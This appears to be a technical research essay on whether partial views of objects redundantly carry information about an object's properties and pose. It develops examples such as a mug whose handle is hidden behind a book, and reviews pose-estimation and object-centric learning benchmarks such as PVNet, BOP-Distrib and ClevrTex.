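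A better candidate is whatever the handle shows, which is either the string or a blank. The handle reveals this exactly, but the head doesn't show whether the print has worn off, which leaves 0.011 bits of doubt, 11 times the original error. If the print wears off on only one hammer in a million, the error is 21 times the original. With longer strings and rarer wear, the smallest possible multiple grows without limit, so no fixed multiple can bound the error for every pair of variables.

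For ordinary objects, this failure may matter very little. One bit of uncertainty about a 1,000-bit string is 0.1 per cent of its entropy, the same proportion as for a single bit. The commenter had already suggested measuring redundancy by the share of a variable's information that the parts have in common, and by that measure the whole string is as redundant as any one of its bits.

Without mediation, such a variable gives only part of the translation guarantee. If Alice describes a pair of scissors by the pivot, the theorem still applies in one direction, so anyone whose latent explains all the agreement between the blades must know where the pivot is. But Alice could add the direction of one blade to her latent, and Bob could add the direction of the other to his. Both latents would then mediate exactly, yet Alice would still have 3.2 bits of uncertainty about Bob's.

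## A mug behind a book: partly hidden objects

A mug's round body and its handle, like the two blades of a pair of scissors, share some information about the object's pose but not all of it. Both show where the mug is and whether it tilts, but only the handle shows which way it faces. If a book hides the handle, an observer across the table can't tell which way the mug faces, because the body doesn't carry that information.

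Whether every piece of the mug carries information about its pose is a separate question from whether the visible patches do. The book affects only the second, because it hides part of the mug without changing it. A photograph of a half-hidden object therefore provides little evidence about whether every piece carries pose information, unless we know which pieces are in view.

### Which way the mug faces

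If we record the mug's direction about its upright axis to the nearest degree, it has 360 possible values and an entropy of 8.5 bits. Suppose the observer knows where the axis is and locates the outer edge of the handle, 7 cm from the axis, to within 0.5 mm. This gives the direction to within about 0.4 degrees. The true value may still round to a neighbouring degree, which leaves about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the handle provides about 7.4 of the 8.5 bits. A measurement five times as precise would provide 8.3 bits.

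A piece of the mug's plain round body carries no information about which way the mug faces, because an identical piece takes its place when the mug turns. Redundancy therefore fails by the full 8.5 bits even when nothing is in front of the mug. Hiding the handle exposes this failure because the handle is the only part that shows the direction.

Labeling a piece would change the result, as it would with the chair's four legs. Someone who knows that a piece comes from exactly opposite the handle can work out the handle's direction from the piece's location. But on a plain mug, only someone who has seen the handle could supply that label, so a fair test leaves it out.

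An observer who sees only part of the mug can still estimate its position and tilt. If the mug is 8 cm across, a piece of its body 3 cm wide and 5 cm high, measured with the same errors of 0.5 mm, locates the axis to within about 1 mm and gives the tilt to within about 0.8 degrees. The piece doesn't show how far up the mug it comes from, so to find the mug's position along the axis, the observer also needs to see the rim or the base, or to know that the mug is standing on the table.

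Position and tilt therefore correspond to the pivot of the scissors, and adding the direction to Λ causes the same problem as before. If we cut the handle in two, both halves show the direction and a piece of the body doesn't. If each half shows it exactly, then by the argument used for the two tufts of fur and the tooth, the errors of any latent over these three pieces add up to at least about 8.5 bits.

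### A logo on the side

Now suppose the mug has a logo that covers 60 of the 360 degrees around its body, and the observer knows where the logo is relative to the handle. A 60-degree piece of the body, about 4 cm wide, includes some of the logo a third of the time, and the observer can then tell the mug's direction. A piece without the logo still rules out the 120 directions in which the logo would have been in view, leaving 240 directions, or 7.9 bits of uncertainty.

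Other decorations give different results for pieces of the same width:

| Decoration | Doubt if the piece shows it | Doubt if the piece misses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.5 bits |
| One logo | 0 | 7.9 bits |
| The same logo on opposite sides | 1 bit | 6.9 bits |
| Six identical flowers, evenly spaced | 2.6 bits | never happens |
| A map of the world, all the way round | 0 | never happens |

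Only the map makes the direction redundant over the pieces of the body. The flowers show only the pattern's offset, as the checks on the tablecloth do. A single logo helps an observer who can't see the handle, as long as the logo is in view, but someone who has never seen this mug learns only which way the logo faces. Most pieces of the body don't show the direction even with the logo.

### What the empty space shows

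Patches can also carry information that no piece of the mug has. Suppose a distant observer looks at the plain mug from the side. The body has a radius of 4 cm and the handle reaches 7 cm from the axis, so the body hides the handle when it points within about 35 degrees of directly away from the observer. If the observer has a clear view and sees no handle, the mug must face one of about 70 directions, which leaves 6.1 bits of uncertainty instead of 8.5. The 2.4-bit reduction comes from the patches on either side of the body, which show the wall behind the mug where a handle could have been.

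If a book covers everything to the right of the mug's axis, seeing no handle on the left still rules out some directions. The handle may be behind the book (180 directions) or behind the left half of the mug's body (35).

| What the observer can see | Directions that hide the handle | Doubt if no handle is visible | Average doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mug | 70 | 6.1 bits | 1.2 bits |
| Only the left half | 215 | 7.7 bits | 4.6 bits |

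The last column assumes that every direction is equally likely and that a visible handle reveals the direction exactly. The book nearly quadruples the average doubt without changing any piece of the mug.

### The edge of the book

The book also makes patches depend on one another. Suppose the book's upright edge crosses two patches, one above the other, and is equally likely to be in any of 64 columns of pixels. An observer who finds the edge in the upper patch knows where it is in the lower one, so the patches share 6 bits. Knowing the mug's shape, material and pose doesn't reduce this, so Λ has to include the book's position.

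Including the book in Λ increases the redundancy error, because a patch elsewhere in the image that shows only the handle provides none of the 6 bits about the book. Leaving the book out moves those 6 bits back into the mediation error.

The book's shadow has a similar effect, and Λ may need to include the lamp too. But the book's edge crosses the mug only from where the observer is standing, while the shadow falls on the mug itself. The shadow therefore also makes pieces of the mug depend on one another, as the changing light did with the car's panels.

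The mug and the book could have separate latents, each applying only to the patches that show that object, much as in the condensation of the hammer with the rubber grip. The hammer's groups of parts are fixed, but a patch that shows the mug in one photograph may show the book in the next, so the observer has to work out from the image which latent applies to which patch. Neighbouring patches also share information about which object they show, because a book that covers one usually covers the other.

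### Pixels that vote

Programs that estimate an object's pose from a photograph provide some evidence about how much the visible patches reveal. *A Summary of the 4th International Workshop on Recovering 6D Object Pose* (2018) reports on a comparison of 15 methods whose scores fell quickly even when only a little of the object was hidden.

*PVNet* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2018) handles partly hidden objects by letting every visible pixel of the object vote on where its key points are. The program is given the object's shape and looks for nine key points, the centre and eight points spread over the surface. A neural network first marks the pixels that show the object, then estimates the direction in the image from each of them to each key point, even if the point is hidden or outside the picture.

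The program then picks two pixels at random and takes the place where their estimated directions cross as a candidate for the key point. It repeats this many times, and each of the object's pixels votes for every candidate that lies within about 8 degrees of the direction estimated at that pixel. The spread of the candidates, weighted by their votes, shows how uncertain each key point is. The program then finds the pose that best fits all nine points, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. As in the chair argument, this works because the object is rigid and its shape is known.

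The team trained the network on LINEMOD, a standard set of photographs of objects in cluttered scenes. They also tested it on Occlusion LINEMOD, where other things hide much of each object, and on images cropped so that only 40 to 60 per cent of the object's area remained. A pose counted as correct if points on the object were misplaced by less than 10 per cent of its diameter on average. These are the results for the eight objects that appear in all three tests:

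| Object | Ordinary images | Partly hidden | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy ape | 43.6% | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| Toy duck | 52.6% | 25.2% | 12.4% |
| Can | 95.5% | 63.3% | 32.9% |
| Drill | 96.4% | 65.7% | 37.0% |
| Average of all eight | 80.5% | 40.8% | 28.1% |

(Over all 13 objects in LINEMOD, the accuracy on ordinary images was 86.3 per cent.)

So the program still got about half as many poses right when the objects were heavily hidden. This is evidence of weak redundancy at most, because the program pools votes from all the visible pixels, and the network also uses the area around each pixel to produce its vote.

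The failures are harder to interpret. An earlier program that estimated the corners of a box around the object directly, without voting, got 6.4 per cent of the partly hidden objects right. When Peng and colleagues used voting to find the same kind of corners, accuracy rose to 33.9 per cent. The images were the same, so most of that difference must come from the method and not from missing information. Using points on the object's surface instead of the box corners raised accuracy to 39.8 per cent. The corners are farther from the visible pixels, so a small error in direction misplaces them more, as with the far corner of the chair.

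Some of the remaining errors come from failing to find the object's outline. *6DoF Object Pose Estimation via Differentiable Proxy Voting Loss* (2020), which builds on the same method, names this as an important cause of wrong poses when much of the object is hidden. But Peng and colleagues also found cropped images whose visible parts were too ambiguous to determine the pose, especially for small objects such as the duck and the ape.

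### More than one right answer

If the handle is out of sight, any single direction a program gives is a guess. *Explaining the Ambiguity of Object Detection and 6D Pose From Visual Data* (2018) was an early attempt to have a network output several poses instead. The usual benchmarks weren't designed for such answers, because they used one list of symmetries per object for every image, whatever was visible.

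In *BOP-Distrib*, Meden, Brazi and colleagues (2024) replaced this with a separate set of correct poses for each image. For every point on an object's surface, they work out in advance which candidate poses would be possible if only that point were visible. For a given image, they keep the poses that all the visible points allow, tolerating a few disagreements so that a feature smaller than about 2.5 mm square doesn't rule out a pose. They then draw the object in each remaining pose and reject any that look noticeably different from the real view. This check rejects a pose that would put a handle where the camera saw none, just as the empty space beside the mug rules out some directions.

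One of their examples is an industrial part with a round core, a six-sided head and a hole. If only the core is visible, the part could be at any angle. Seeing the sides of the head narrows the possible angles to six, and seeing the hole leaves one. If we measure angles in one-degree steps, the uncertainty falls from 8.5 bits to 2.6 and then to zero.

The same calculation could test redundancy by checking whether each piece allows only the poses that the whole object allows. On the plain mug, a body piece allows all 360 directions and the handle allows one, so the handle alone determines the mug's direction. Other objects may need more than one piece to determine it. If one piece allows three directions 120 degrees apart and another allows two directions 180 degrees apart, they can have only one direction in common. Combining them therefore removes all the uncertainty, although the first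 piece alone leaves 1.6 bits and the second leaves 1 bit.

Meden and colleagues rescored existing programs with the new answers on T-LESS, a set of images of 30 industrial parts with little surface texture. Of 30 leading programs trained on these parts, 29 had scored above or close to 80 per cent under the old rules, but only four still scored above 80. The best program that used colour images alone fell from 89.4 to 59.5 per cent and from first place to fifth, while another rose from twelfth to third. The best program that also used depth fell only from 93.4 to 87.8 per cent.

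They attribute these losses to wrong poses that the old rules had accepted. The old list might treat a part as symmetrical even when a visible hole showed which way it was turned. Many programs had evidently missed a small visible piece that determined the pose, so their low scores don't show that the visible patches lacked the information. On YCB-V, a set of household objects with fewer symmetries, the leading programs lost only 2 to 6 points.

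The new benchmark can also score programs that return a set of poses. Precision is the share of a program's answers that are close to a correct pose, weighted by the program's confidence. Recall is how much of the set of correct poses the program finds. In *Corr2Distrib*, Brazi, Meden and colleagues (2025) tested a new method against two earlier ones, SpyroPose and LiePose. The last row gives the precision and recall of a leading single-pose program that was also trained on real photographs.

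| Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| SpyroPose | 33% | 48% |
| LiePose | 25% | 71% |
| Corr2Distrib | 26% | 72% |
| Leading single-pose program | 55% | 36% |

These figures measure errors in three dimensions, which are hard to keep small without depth data. When Brazi and colleagues measured errors in the image instead, Corr2Distrib's precision was 62 per cent and its recall was 89 per cent.

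Corr2Distrib is especially relevant to redundancy because it starts with each pixel separately. It matches a pixel to all the points on the object that it could show and calculates a rotation from each match. This set of rotations is too large because each pixel's estimate is based on that pixel alone. The method then keeps the rotations that are consistent with many pixels, including those that show distinctive features. A single pixel therefore leaves the pose more uncertain than the whole visible surface does. The method still proposes too many poses when the distinguishing feature is very small in the image.

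### Picking up the mug

*THE-Pose* (2025) describes a mug as effectively cylindrical once its handle is hidden, and its program then stops estimating the mug's rotation about its axis. The paper reports that an older method always treats the mug as asymmetrical and gives wrong rotations when the handle is hidden. *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty* (2025) describes a similar case, a cylindrical object whose pose is clear only while a small indent is visible.

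The direction of a mug's handle matters for grasping the mug, even when the handle is hidden. Jin, Funk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SE(3)-PoseFlow* with a robot arm and a real mug. Their program generates many possible poses from one view. The poses all agreed when the handle was visible. When the mug's body hid the handle, the poses still agreed on where the mug was but spread over several directions about the upright axis.

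When the robot planned its grasp from a single pose, it picked up the mug in 9 of 10 attempts with the handle visible and 6 of 10 with it hidden. When it planned for many poses at once, it succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with the handle visible and 9 of 10 with it hidden. With the handle hidden, it switched to gripping the mug from above, which works whichever way the mug faces. Ten attempts per condition is a small sample, but the change of grip makes sense because gripping from above requires only the information that the visible patches still provided. Jin and colleagues also had the robot move its camera to reduce the uncertainty, which helps because the handle is hidden only from some viewpoints.

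### The best recent scores

Programs have become much better at finding partly hidden objects since 2018. Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues (2025), in *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation*, report average scores over seven sets of images, including Occlusion LINEMOD and T-LESS. The best score was 85.6 per cent for objects that a program had seen in training, and 82.1 per cent for new objects, whose three-dimensional models the program received shortly before the test. Both programs had the exact shape of each object, and the scores count only objects with at least 10 per cent of their outline area visible.

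Two of the three error measures behind these scores use the fixed lists of symmetries that Meden and colleagues criticised, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The third compares only the visible surface and treats poses that look the same as equally correct. The organisers leave it out of their newer tasks because it is slow to compute and needs depth images. In 2026 the challenge turned to locating objects from descriptions in ordinary language (R6D workshop, 2026).

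On Occlusion LINEMOD, Jin and colleagues' program estimated 53.7 per cent of poses to within 10 degrees and 5 cm, against 48.2 per cent for the best of the earlier generative programs they tested. Their program uses depth as well as colour, and they measured accuracy by a different standard from PVNet's, so the two programs' results can't be compared directly.

Finding the pose is harder without a model of the exact object. *ASM-6D* (Choi, Kim and Figueroa, 2026) uses only a general model of each kind of object. On ROPE, a set of about 65,000 real photographs, its average error was 1.2 cm in position but 23 degrees in rotation. The previous best figures in the paper's comparison were 1.3 cm and 31 degrees. Hiding the mug's handle also removes information about its rotation, but these averages don't separate partly hidden objects from fully visible ones. On HouseCat6D, a set of household objects,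 the estimated box around the object overlapped the true one by at least half in 85.7 per cent of cases, up from 80.6 per cent for the previous best program.

### Filling in the hidden side

ASM-6D also fills in the shape of the hidden side. Choi and colleagues fitted the same grid of 642 numbered points to 4,385 computer models of 156 kinds of object, so that the program could learn how shapes vary within each kind. Given a partial view, it generates up to 40 complete versions of the object and finds the pose, size and shape that best fit each one. For a partly hidden cup, some versions have a handle and others don't.

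Some of this information comes from the visible piece. A curved strip of a mug shows the mug's radius, and an observer who knows that mugs are round can work out where the back is. The piece may also show the object's proportions. When Choi and colleagues limited their program to the average shape for each kind of object, its overlap score on ROPE fell from 31.0 to 19.8.

The handle is different, because the visible part of the body may carry no information about it. Suppose nine in ten of the cups in a café have handles, and cup bodies look the same with or without a handle. Seeing only part of a cup's body leaves an observer's uncertainty about whether it has a handle unchanged at 0.47 bits, so any confidence comes from background knowledge.

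If cups with handles usually have thicker walls, the body gives some information about the handle, as with the matched hammer. But this information is only about which features usually go together. If someone snaps off the handle behind the book, the visible patches and the completed shape stay the same. The infants who watched the moving rod had the same problem, since the part behind the block was sometimes missing.

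An observer who is certain that the mug has a handle still can't tell from the plain body which way it points. When only the left half of the mug is in view and no handle is visible, the handle could point in any of 215 directions. A completed shape has to show it in one of them, and that guess can look as precise as a measurement.

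## Rendered scenes: measuring the claim where the answer is known

To check a guess about the mug's hidden handle, someone has to move the book. In a rendered scene the answer is already known, because the program draws the scene from a list of every object's shape, material, colour and pose. A researcher can check guesses made from a piece of an object against this list in thousands of scenes, and can change one property of an object while keeping everything else the same.

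### Ninety-six kinds of object

The best-known scenes of this kind come from *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a test of whether programs can answer questions about pictures. It includes 100,000 generated pictures of simple solids on a grey background. Each scene has three to ten objects in random positions, and the camera and lights shift slightly from one picture to the next. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, is small or large, is made of shiny metal or matte rubber, and has one of eight colours. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 combinations. If all are equally likely, describing an object apart from its pose takes log₂ 96, or about 6.6 bits.

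Colour accounts for 3 of those bits, and nearly any piece reveals it. Material accounts for 1 bit and is a little harder to identify, since a metal piece reflecting an even stretch of grey floor can look like rubber. How much a piece reveals about shape (1.6 bits) and size (1 bit) depends on where it comes from. Suppose an observer can measure the curvature of a very small piece but can't see any edges. Suppose also that the cylinders are as tall as they are wide, and that the piece is equally likely to come from anywhere on the surface except the base.

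| Curvature of the piece | Where it could come from | Doubt about shape | Doubt about size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved in every direction | A sphere | 0 | 0 |
| Curved in one direction | The side of a cylinder | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | A cube or the top of a cylinder | 0.65 bits | 1 bit |

A fifth of a cylinder's exposed surface is flat, so five of every six flat pieces come from cubes. Flat pieces make up 40 per cent of the total and each leaves 1.65 bits of uncertainty, which averages 0.66 bits over all pieces. On average, a tiny piece therefore gives nine-tenths of the description of a CLEVR object, provided the observer can also read its colour and material. But a tiny flat piece leaves the size completely open. To reveal the size, a piece has to reach two opposite edges of the face, just as a piece of checked cloth has to contain two parallel boundaries.

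An observer who can also tell which way the piece faces does better on average. A flat piece that faces sideways must come from a cube. But one that faces upwards is equally likely to come from a cube or a cylinder, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the shape, more than if the observer knew only that the piece was flat.

As with the plain mug, an object's appearance doesn't always determine its pose. Turning a sphere or an upright cylinder makes no visible difference, and a cube looks the same after every quarter turn.

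### What the full description leaves to test

Let Λ be the full description of a scene, including the camera and the lights. A renderer without random noise always draws the same picture from the same description, so nothing about any patch remains uncertain once Λ is known. Two patches can't share uncertainty that neither of them has:

I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ H(X1|Λ) = 0

Mediation therefore holds automatically, whatever the scene contains, and only redundancy is left to test. Redundancy fails badly for this Λ, because a piece of one cube doesn't reveal the colour of a sphere on the other side of the scene.

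If Λ is only the 6.6-bit description of one object, mediation can fail again. Wentworth and Lorell explain that an exact natural latent over two pieces amounts to a constraint f₁(X1) = f₂(X2) that always holds, where the pieces are independent given the shared value. A cube's colour satisfies the equality, since both pieces must show the same colour. But two pieces of the same face also share the lighting, as the car's panels did, so they can still be dependent once the colour is known.

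Moving the camera, the lights and the object's pose into the background knowledge B makes the picture fully predictable again, provided B also covers the other objects. Mediation is then automatic once more. It is a real test only when Λ and B together leave out something that affects the picture. (Some renderers trace randomly chosen rays of light, which leaves a fine grain in the picture. If the grain in one patch is independent of the grain in the next, it doesn't affect the argument.)

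### Plotting loss against size

To measure redundancy, a researcher would first draw many scenes and choose a property, such as size. The renderer records which object each pixel belongs to, so the researcher can cut out patches that each lie entirely within one object. The researcher should pick the patch locations at random, without regard to the property.

Next, the researcher trains a network on patches of one width. For each patch, the network gives a probability for every possible value of the property. Its loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct value, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit. The researcher measures the average loss on new scenes. They then repeat the process with wider patches, up to the whole object, and plot the loss against the width.

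The expected loss has two components:

expected loss = H(Λ|Xi,B) + D

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the network's. It can't be negative, so the expected loss is an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. B includes everything the network learned from the training scenes, such as the fact that there are only eight colours.

A low loss therefore confirms redundancy, but a high loss may only mean that the network predicts badly. A network that ignores the patch and gives all eight colours the same probability has a loss of 3 bits, even when the patch is bright red. Overconfidence also raises the loss. If a network always gives one of the two sizes a probability of 0.99 but is right only 80 per cent of the time, its loss is 1.34 bits. That is worse than the 1 bit it would get by giving both sizes equal probability, although the patch can't leave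 more than 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the size.

The same caution applies to the shortfall, the information that the rest of the object would add. Subtracting the loss for the whole object from the loss for a piece only estimates the shortfall, because the difference between two upper limits is neither an upper nor a lower limit. The loss for the piece alone is an upper limit on the shortfall, though a loose one.

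Refuting redundancy takes a different method, which the renderer makes possible. The researcher could draw a small cube and then a large one whose front face covers the same place. If a patch from the middle of the face is identical in both pictures, no network can infer the cube's size from that patch. In practice, the larger cube would change the light bouncing off the floor and make the patches slightly different, so the researcher would have to decide how small a difference the observer can detect.

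The renderer also records where on the object each patch came from. Sorting the losses by location would show whether any area, such as the middle of a flat face, has a much higher loss than the average.

No published study appears to have made these measurements on pieces of rendered objects, for redundancy or for mediation.

### Why mediation is harder

Testing redundancy involves predicting a property with a few possible values, whereas testing mediation involves comparing two patches, and a colour patch 16 pixels square takes 6,144 bits to store. The mediation error is the uncertainty about one patch given Λ and B, minus the uncertainty that remains once the other patch is also known. A network that predicts pixels can put an upper limit on each uncertainty. But even if the true uncertainties were only a tenth of the storage size, a 1 per cent error in estimating one of them would be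 about 6 bits, nearly as much as the full description of a CLEVR object.

A simpler approach is to train a network to tell whether two patches come from the same object or from two objects with the same Λ and B. If the network beats guessing on new scenes, patches of one object share something that Λ and B don't explain. If it doesn't, the patches may still share something that the network failed to detect. So a trained network can refute mediation but not confirm it, and the reverse is true for redundancy.

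The closest published measurements divide up something other than an object. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) splits a network's internal state Z into two halves, Z1 and Z2, and measures how redundantly they represent a property S, such as the location of obstacles:

R = I(S;Z1) + I(S;Z2) − I(S;Z)

R is 1 if both halves contain the same bit S, and −1 if S is the parity of two independent bits, one in each half. R was positive throughout the experiments, so redundancy outweighed synergy. The formula would also work for two pieces of a cube, but a positive R doesn't mean that either piece determines S.

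In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) divided photographs into bands by fineness of detail and trained networks on one band at a time. With any single band, the networks correctly identified more than 60 per cent of ImageNet photographs, even when people couldn't recognise anything in that band. For a set of smaller photographs, they estimated that pairs of bands carry a lot of redundant and synergistic information about the kind of object, and little that is unique to one band, except for the band where the pictures vary most. These estimates assume that the data follow bell curves, which may be a poor approximation. Each band also draws on the whole photograph, so these results don't measure how much information a piece from one place carries.

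### Errors measured on irises

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell calculated both errors for a classic dataset with four measurements of each of about 150 irises. A standard program sorted the flowers into clusters, and Λ is the cluster a flower belongs to. They ran the program twice from different starting points to represent two observers who learn separately.

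The redundancy error is the information about the cluster that is lost when one measurement is left out:

| Measurement left out | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.021 bits | 0.034 bits |
| Sepal width | 0.011 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Petal length | 0.048 bits | 0.031 bits |
| Petal width | 0.089 bits | 0.177 bits |

The errors range from 0.3 to 11 per cent of the cluster's entropy, which is 1.57 bits. These errors are small, but they measure only weak redundancy, since the observer still has the other three measurements.

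Knowing all four measurements still leaves 0.099 bits of uncertainty about the cluster. From these figures, the theory predicts that knowing a flower's cluster in one run leaves at most 0.37 or 0.44 bits of uncertainty about its cluster in the other, depending on the direction. The actual uncertainty was 0.22 bits in both directions. The two runs also give slightly different probabilities for which flowers will occur, but the prediction ignores this difference because the authors didn't know how to account for it.

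The mediation error is exactly zero only because the program assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster. Real irises don't fit that assumption. Among the *Iris setosa* flowers in the collection, the correlation between sepal length and width is about 0.74. For quantities that follow a bell curve, this is nearly 0.6 bits of shared information that the species doesn't explain.

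### When objects can be recovered without labels

Even if every piece of an object revealed its properties, a program would still have to work out which pieces belong together. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proved that under certain conditions a program can do this without being told what the objects are.

Each object has a slot, a list of M numbers for properties such as position, size and colour. A renderer turns the slots into a picture. It must be smooth, and different slots must always give different pictures. It must also satisfy compositionality, which requires every pixel to depend on at most one slot, and irreducibility, which requires that the pixels of one object can't be divided into two groups that depend on separate information.

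To make irreducibility precise, Brady and colleagues count dimensions. If someone changes the numbers in a slot very slightly, the pixels in a group S change too, and rank(S) is the number of independent ways in which they can do so. For every division of an object's pixels into two groups, S1 and S2, irreducibility requires

rank(S1) + rank(S2) > rank(S1 ∪ S2)

The left side exceeds the right by the number of dimensions the two groups share, so the condition is that they share at least one.

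The theorem applies to any model that smoothly converts pictures into its own slots and can rebuild every picture exactly, drawing each pixel from only one slot and using no more numbers than the true slots have. Each of the model's slots must then match one true object, although the slots may be in a different order and encode the objects differently.

The proof is a counting argument. If one slot produced two whole objects, it would need 2M numbers but has only M. If the model split an object between two slots, both would have to store the dimensions that the two groups of pixels share, and the model has no room for duplicates because it has exactly as many numbers as the scene requires.

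Redundancy asks for much more than irreducibility. In the same terms, it requires each group to have rank M by itself, so that the groups share all M dimensions and not just one. Some of the earlier objects illustrate the difference:

| Object and its two groups | Whole object | First group | Second group | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid chair: seat and back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Scissors flat on a table: two blades | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
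| Hammer that never moves: head and handle in unrelated shades | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The chair meets both requirements for this division. The scissors count as a single object under the theorem, although neither blade's direction can be inferred from the other blade. The hammer counts as two objects, but if it could also move, its head and handle would share its pose and it would count as one.

Irreducibility implies a form of weak redundancy. Let S1 be a single pixel in a black-and-white picture. The pixel can only get lighter or darker, so it has rank 1. For the two groups to share a dimension, the remaining pixels must have the full rank M. Leaving out any one pixel therefore loses nothing, at least as measured by rank. But one pixel can't have rank M unless M is 1, so no object with two or more properties meets the strong condition for every division.

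Counting dimensions also ignores some of the uncertainty that bits would measure. A change too faint for any camera to detect still counts as a full dimension. And because rank depends only on small changes, a piece of chair leg has rank 6 even if it could belong to any of four identical legs.

Brady and colleagues deliberately avoided a statistical definition of objects because pixels of different objects can also share information. For example, seeing a coffee cup makes a table more likely. Their theorem allows any such dependence between objects.

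Of 180 models trained on artificial data to test the theorem, those that came close to meeting both requirements (exact rebuilding and one slot per pixel) recovered the true slots. Three existing types of model, trained on pictures of simple flat shapes, also tended to do better the closer they came to meeting the requirements. These models had more numbers per slot than the theorem allows, and seem to have used the extra room to store information about other objects. The theorem doesn't cover reflections, see-through objects or pixels on the border between two objects, so it strictly excludes the metal objects in CLEVR, which reflect their neighbours.

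### Finding objects among textures

By 2021, programs that learn to find objects without labels did so well on simple scenes like CLEVR's that their results were nearly the same on some of the usual measures. *ClevrTex* (Karazija, Laina and Rupprecht, 2021) made the scenes harder by covering the objects and the background with 60 materials, such as brick, fabric and forest floor. The objects are cubes, spheres, cylinders and monkey heads in three sizes. Many materials also roughen the surface or make holes in it. The textures give even the spheres and cylinders a visible orientation, much as the map around the mug does.

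One of their test sets has camouflaged scenes, where the objects and background are all made of the same material. The figures below are average overlaps between the regions a program found and the true regions, where 100 per cent is a perfect match.

| Program | CLEVR | ClevrTex | Camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAIR (adapted) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GNM | 59.9% | 42.3% | 17.6% |
| DTI-Sprites | 48.7% | 33.8% | 27.5% |
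| IODINE | 45.1% | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| Slot Attention | 36.6% | 22.6% | 19.8% |

Karazija and colleagues found that many of the programs grouped pixels by colour. This works in CLEVR because each object has a single colour, visible in nearly every piece. When they put plain objects on textured backgrounds, Slot Attention's score rose to 62.6 per cent. On the camouflaged scenes, the better programs tended to separate light areas from dark ones.

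The camouflaged scenes also show why a program's failure to find objects doesn't count against the claim about pieces. A large enough piece of a brick-covered cube shows that the cube is covered in brick. But the background is covered in brick too, so the material doesn't help the program find the cube's edges. Conversely, a program can find the edges of a poster without being able to infer the rest of the poster from one corner.

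Motion is another way to tell objects apart, as it was for the infants watching the rod. *Unsupervised Multi-object Segmentation by Predicting Probable Motion Patterns* (2022) describes a model that learned from moving scenes but needs only a still picture to find objects. It outperformed models that learn by reconstructing appearance, and its lead was larger on the textured and camouflaged scenes than on CLEVR.

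### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Most recent programs build on Slot Attention, in which a fixed number of slots compete for the patches of a picture. During training, the program reconstructs the picture, or a network's description of it, from the slots. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these programs on ClevrTex, including SmoothSA, which it introduces. DIAS comes from *Slot Attention with Re-Initialization and Self-Distillation* (2025). The last two rows are from *Does Attention-Guided Masking Really Help Object Discovery in Object-Centric Learning?* (2026), in which Tao, Han and colleagues retrained SmoothSA with two ways of hiding patches.

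| Program | Average overlap | Objects told apart |
|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 46.3% | 77.1% |
| DINOSAUR | 52.8% | 89.4% |
| SmoothSA | 58.9% | 82.2% |
| DIAS | 61.9% | 79.1% |
| SmoothSA, patches hidden at random | 58.4% | 81.8% |
| SmoothSA, difficult patches hidden more often | 53.0% | 75.6% |

The second score ignores the background and measures how often a program correctly classifies two object pixels as belonging to the same object or to different ones, corrected for chance. DINOSAUR scores best on this but is less accurate about where objects end and the background begins.

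The best overlap has risen from 42 to 62 per cent since 2021. Some of the gain comes from the newer programs' use of DINOv2, a network already trained on a huge number of photographs. They also work with larger pictures. *Unsupervised Structural Scene Decomposition via Foreground-Aware Slot Attention with Pseudo-Mask Guidance* (2025) reports that a model trained only on photographs of everyday scenes also finds objects in ClevrTex, with outlines close to the true ones, although it has trouble separating objects in very crowded pictures.

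These scores are evidence that the patches of an object have enough in common for a program to group them, even under varied textures, but they don't show that one patch is enough to determine the object's properties. DINOv2 compares all the patches in a picture with one another, so its description of one patch can include information from the others. Each slot then combines the descriptions of many patches. The scores also measure only which pixels a program groups together, so a slot could have a perfect outline without recording that the object is a large brick cube.

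Questions about the objects come closer to testing what the slots contain. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), programs answered questions about ClevrTex scenes with new combinations of properties. In one comparison, programs that used slots built from DINOv2's descriptions were 6 to 12 percentage points more accurate than programs that used the descriptions themselves, but the gain was less than 2 points on two other sets of scenes. The slots evidently preserve many of the objects' properties, but they still draw on every visible patch.

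Hiding patches during training is more relevant to mediation. In half of their training steps, Tao and colleagues left only 24 of 256 patches visible and had the program reconstruct the others from those patches and the slots. They hide most of the patches because a program can otherwise fill the gaps from neighbouring patches and make little use of the slots. If the slots explained everything the patches share, the visible patches wouldn't help, so comparing the program's errors with and without them would roughly show what the slots leave unexplained. Testing redundancy as well would require the program to build its slot from one patch, cut out before DINOv2 has compared it with the rest.
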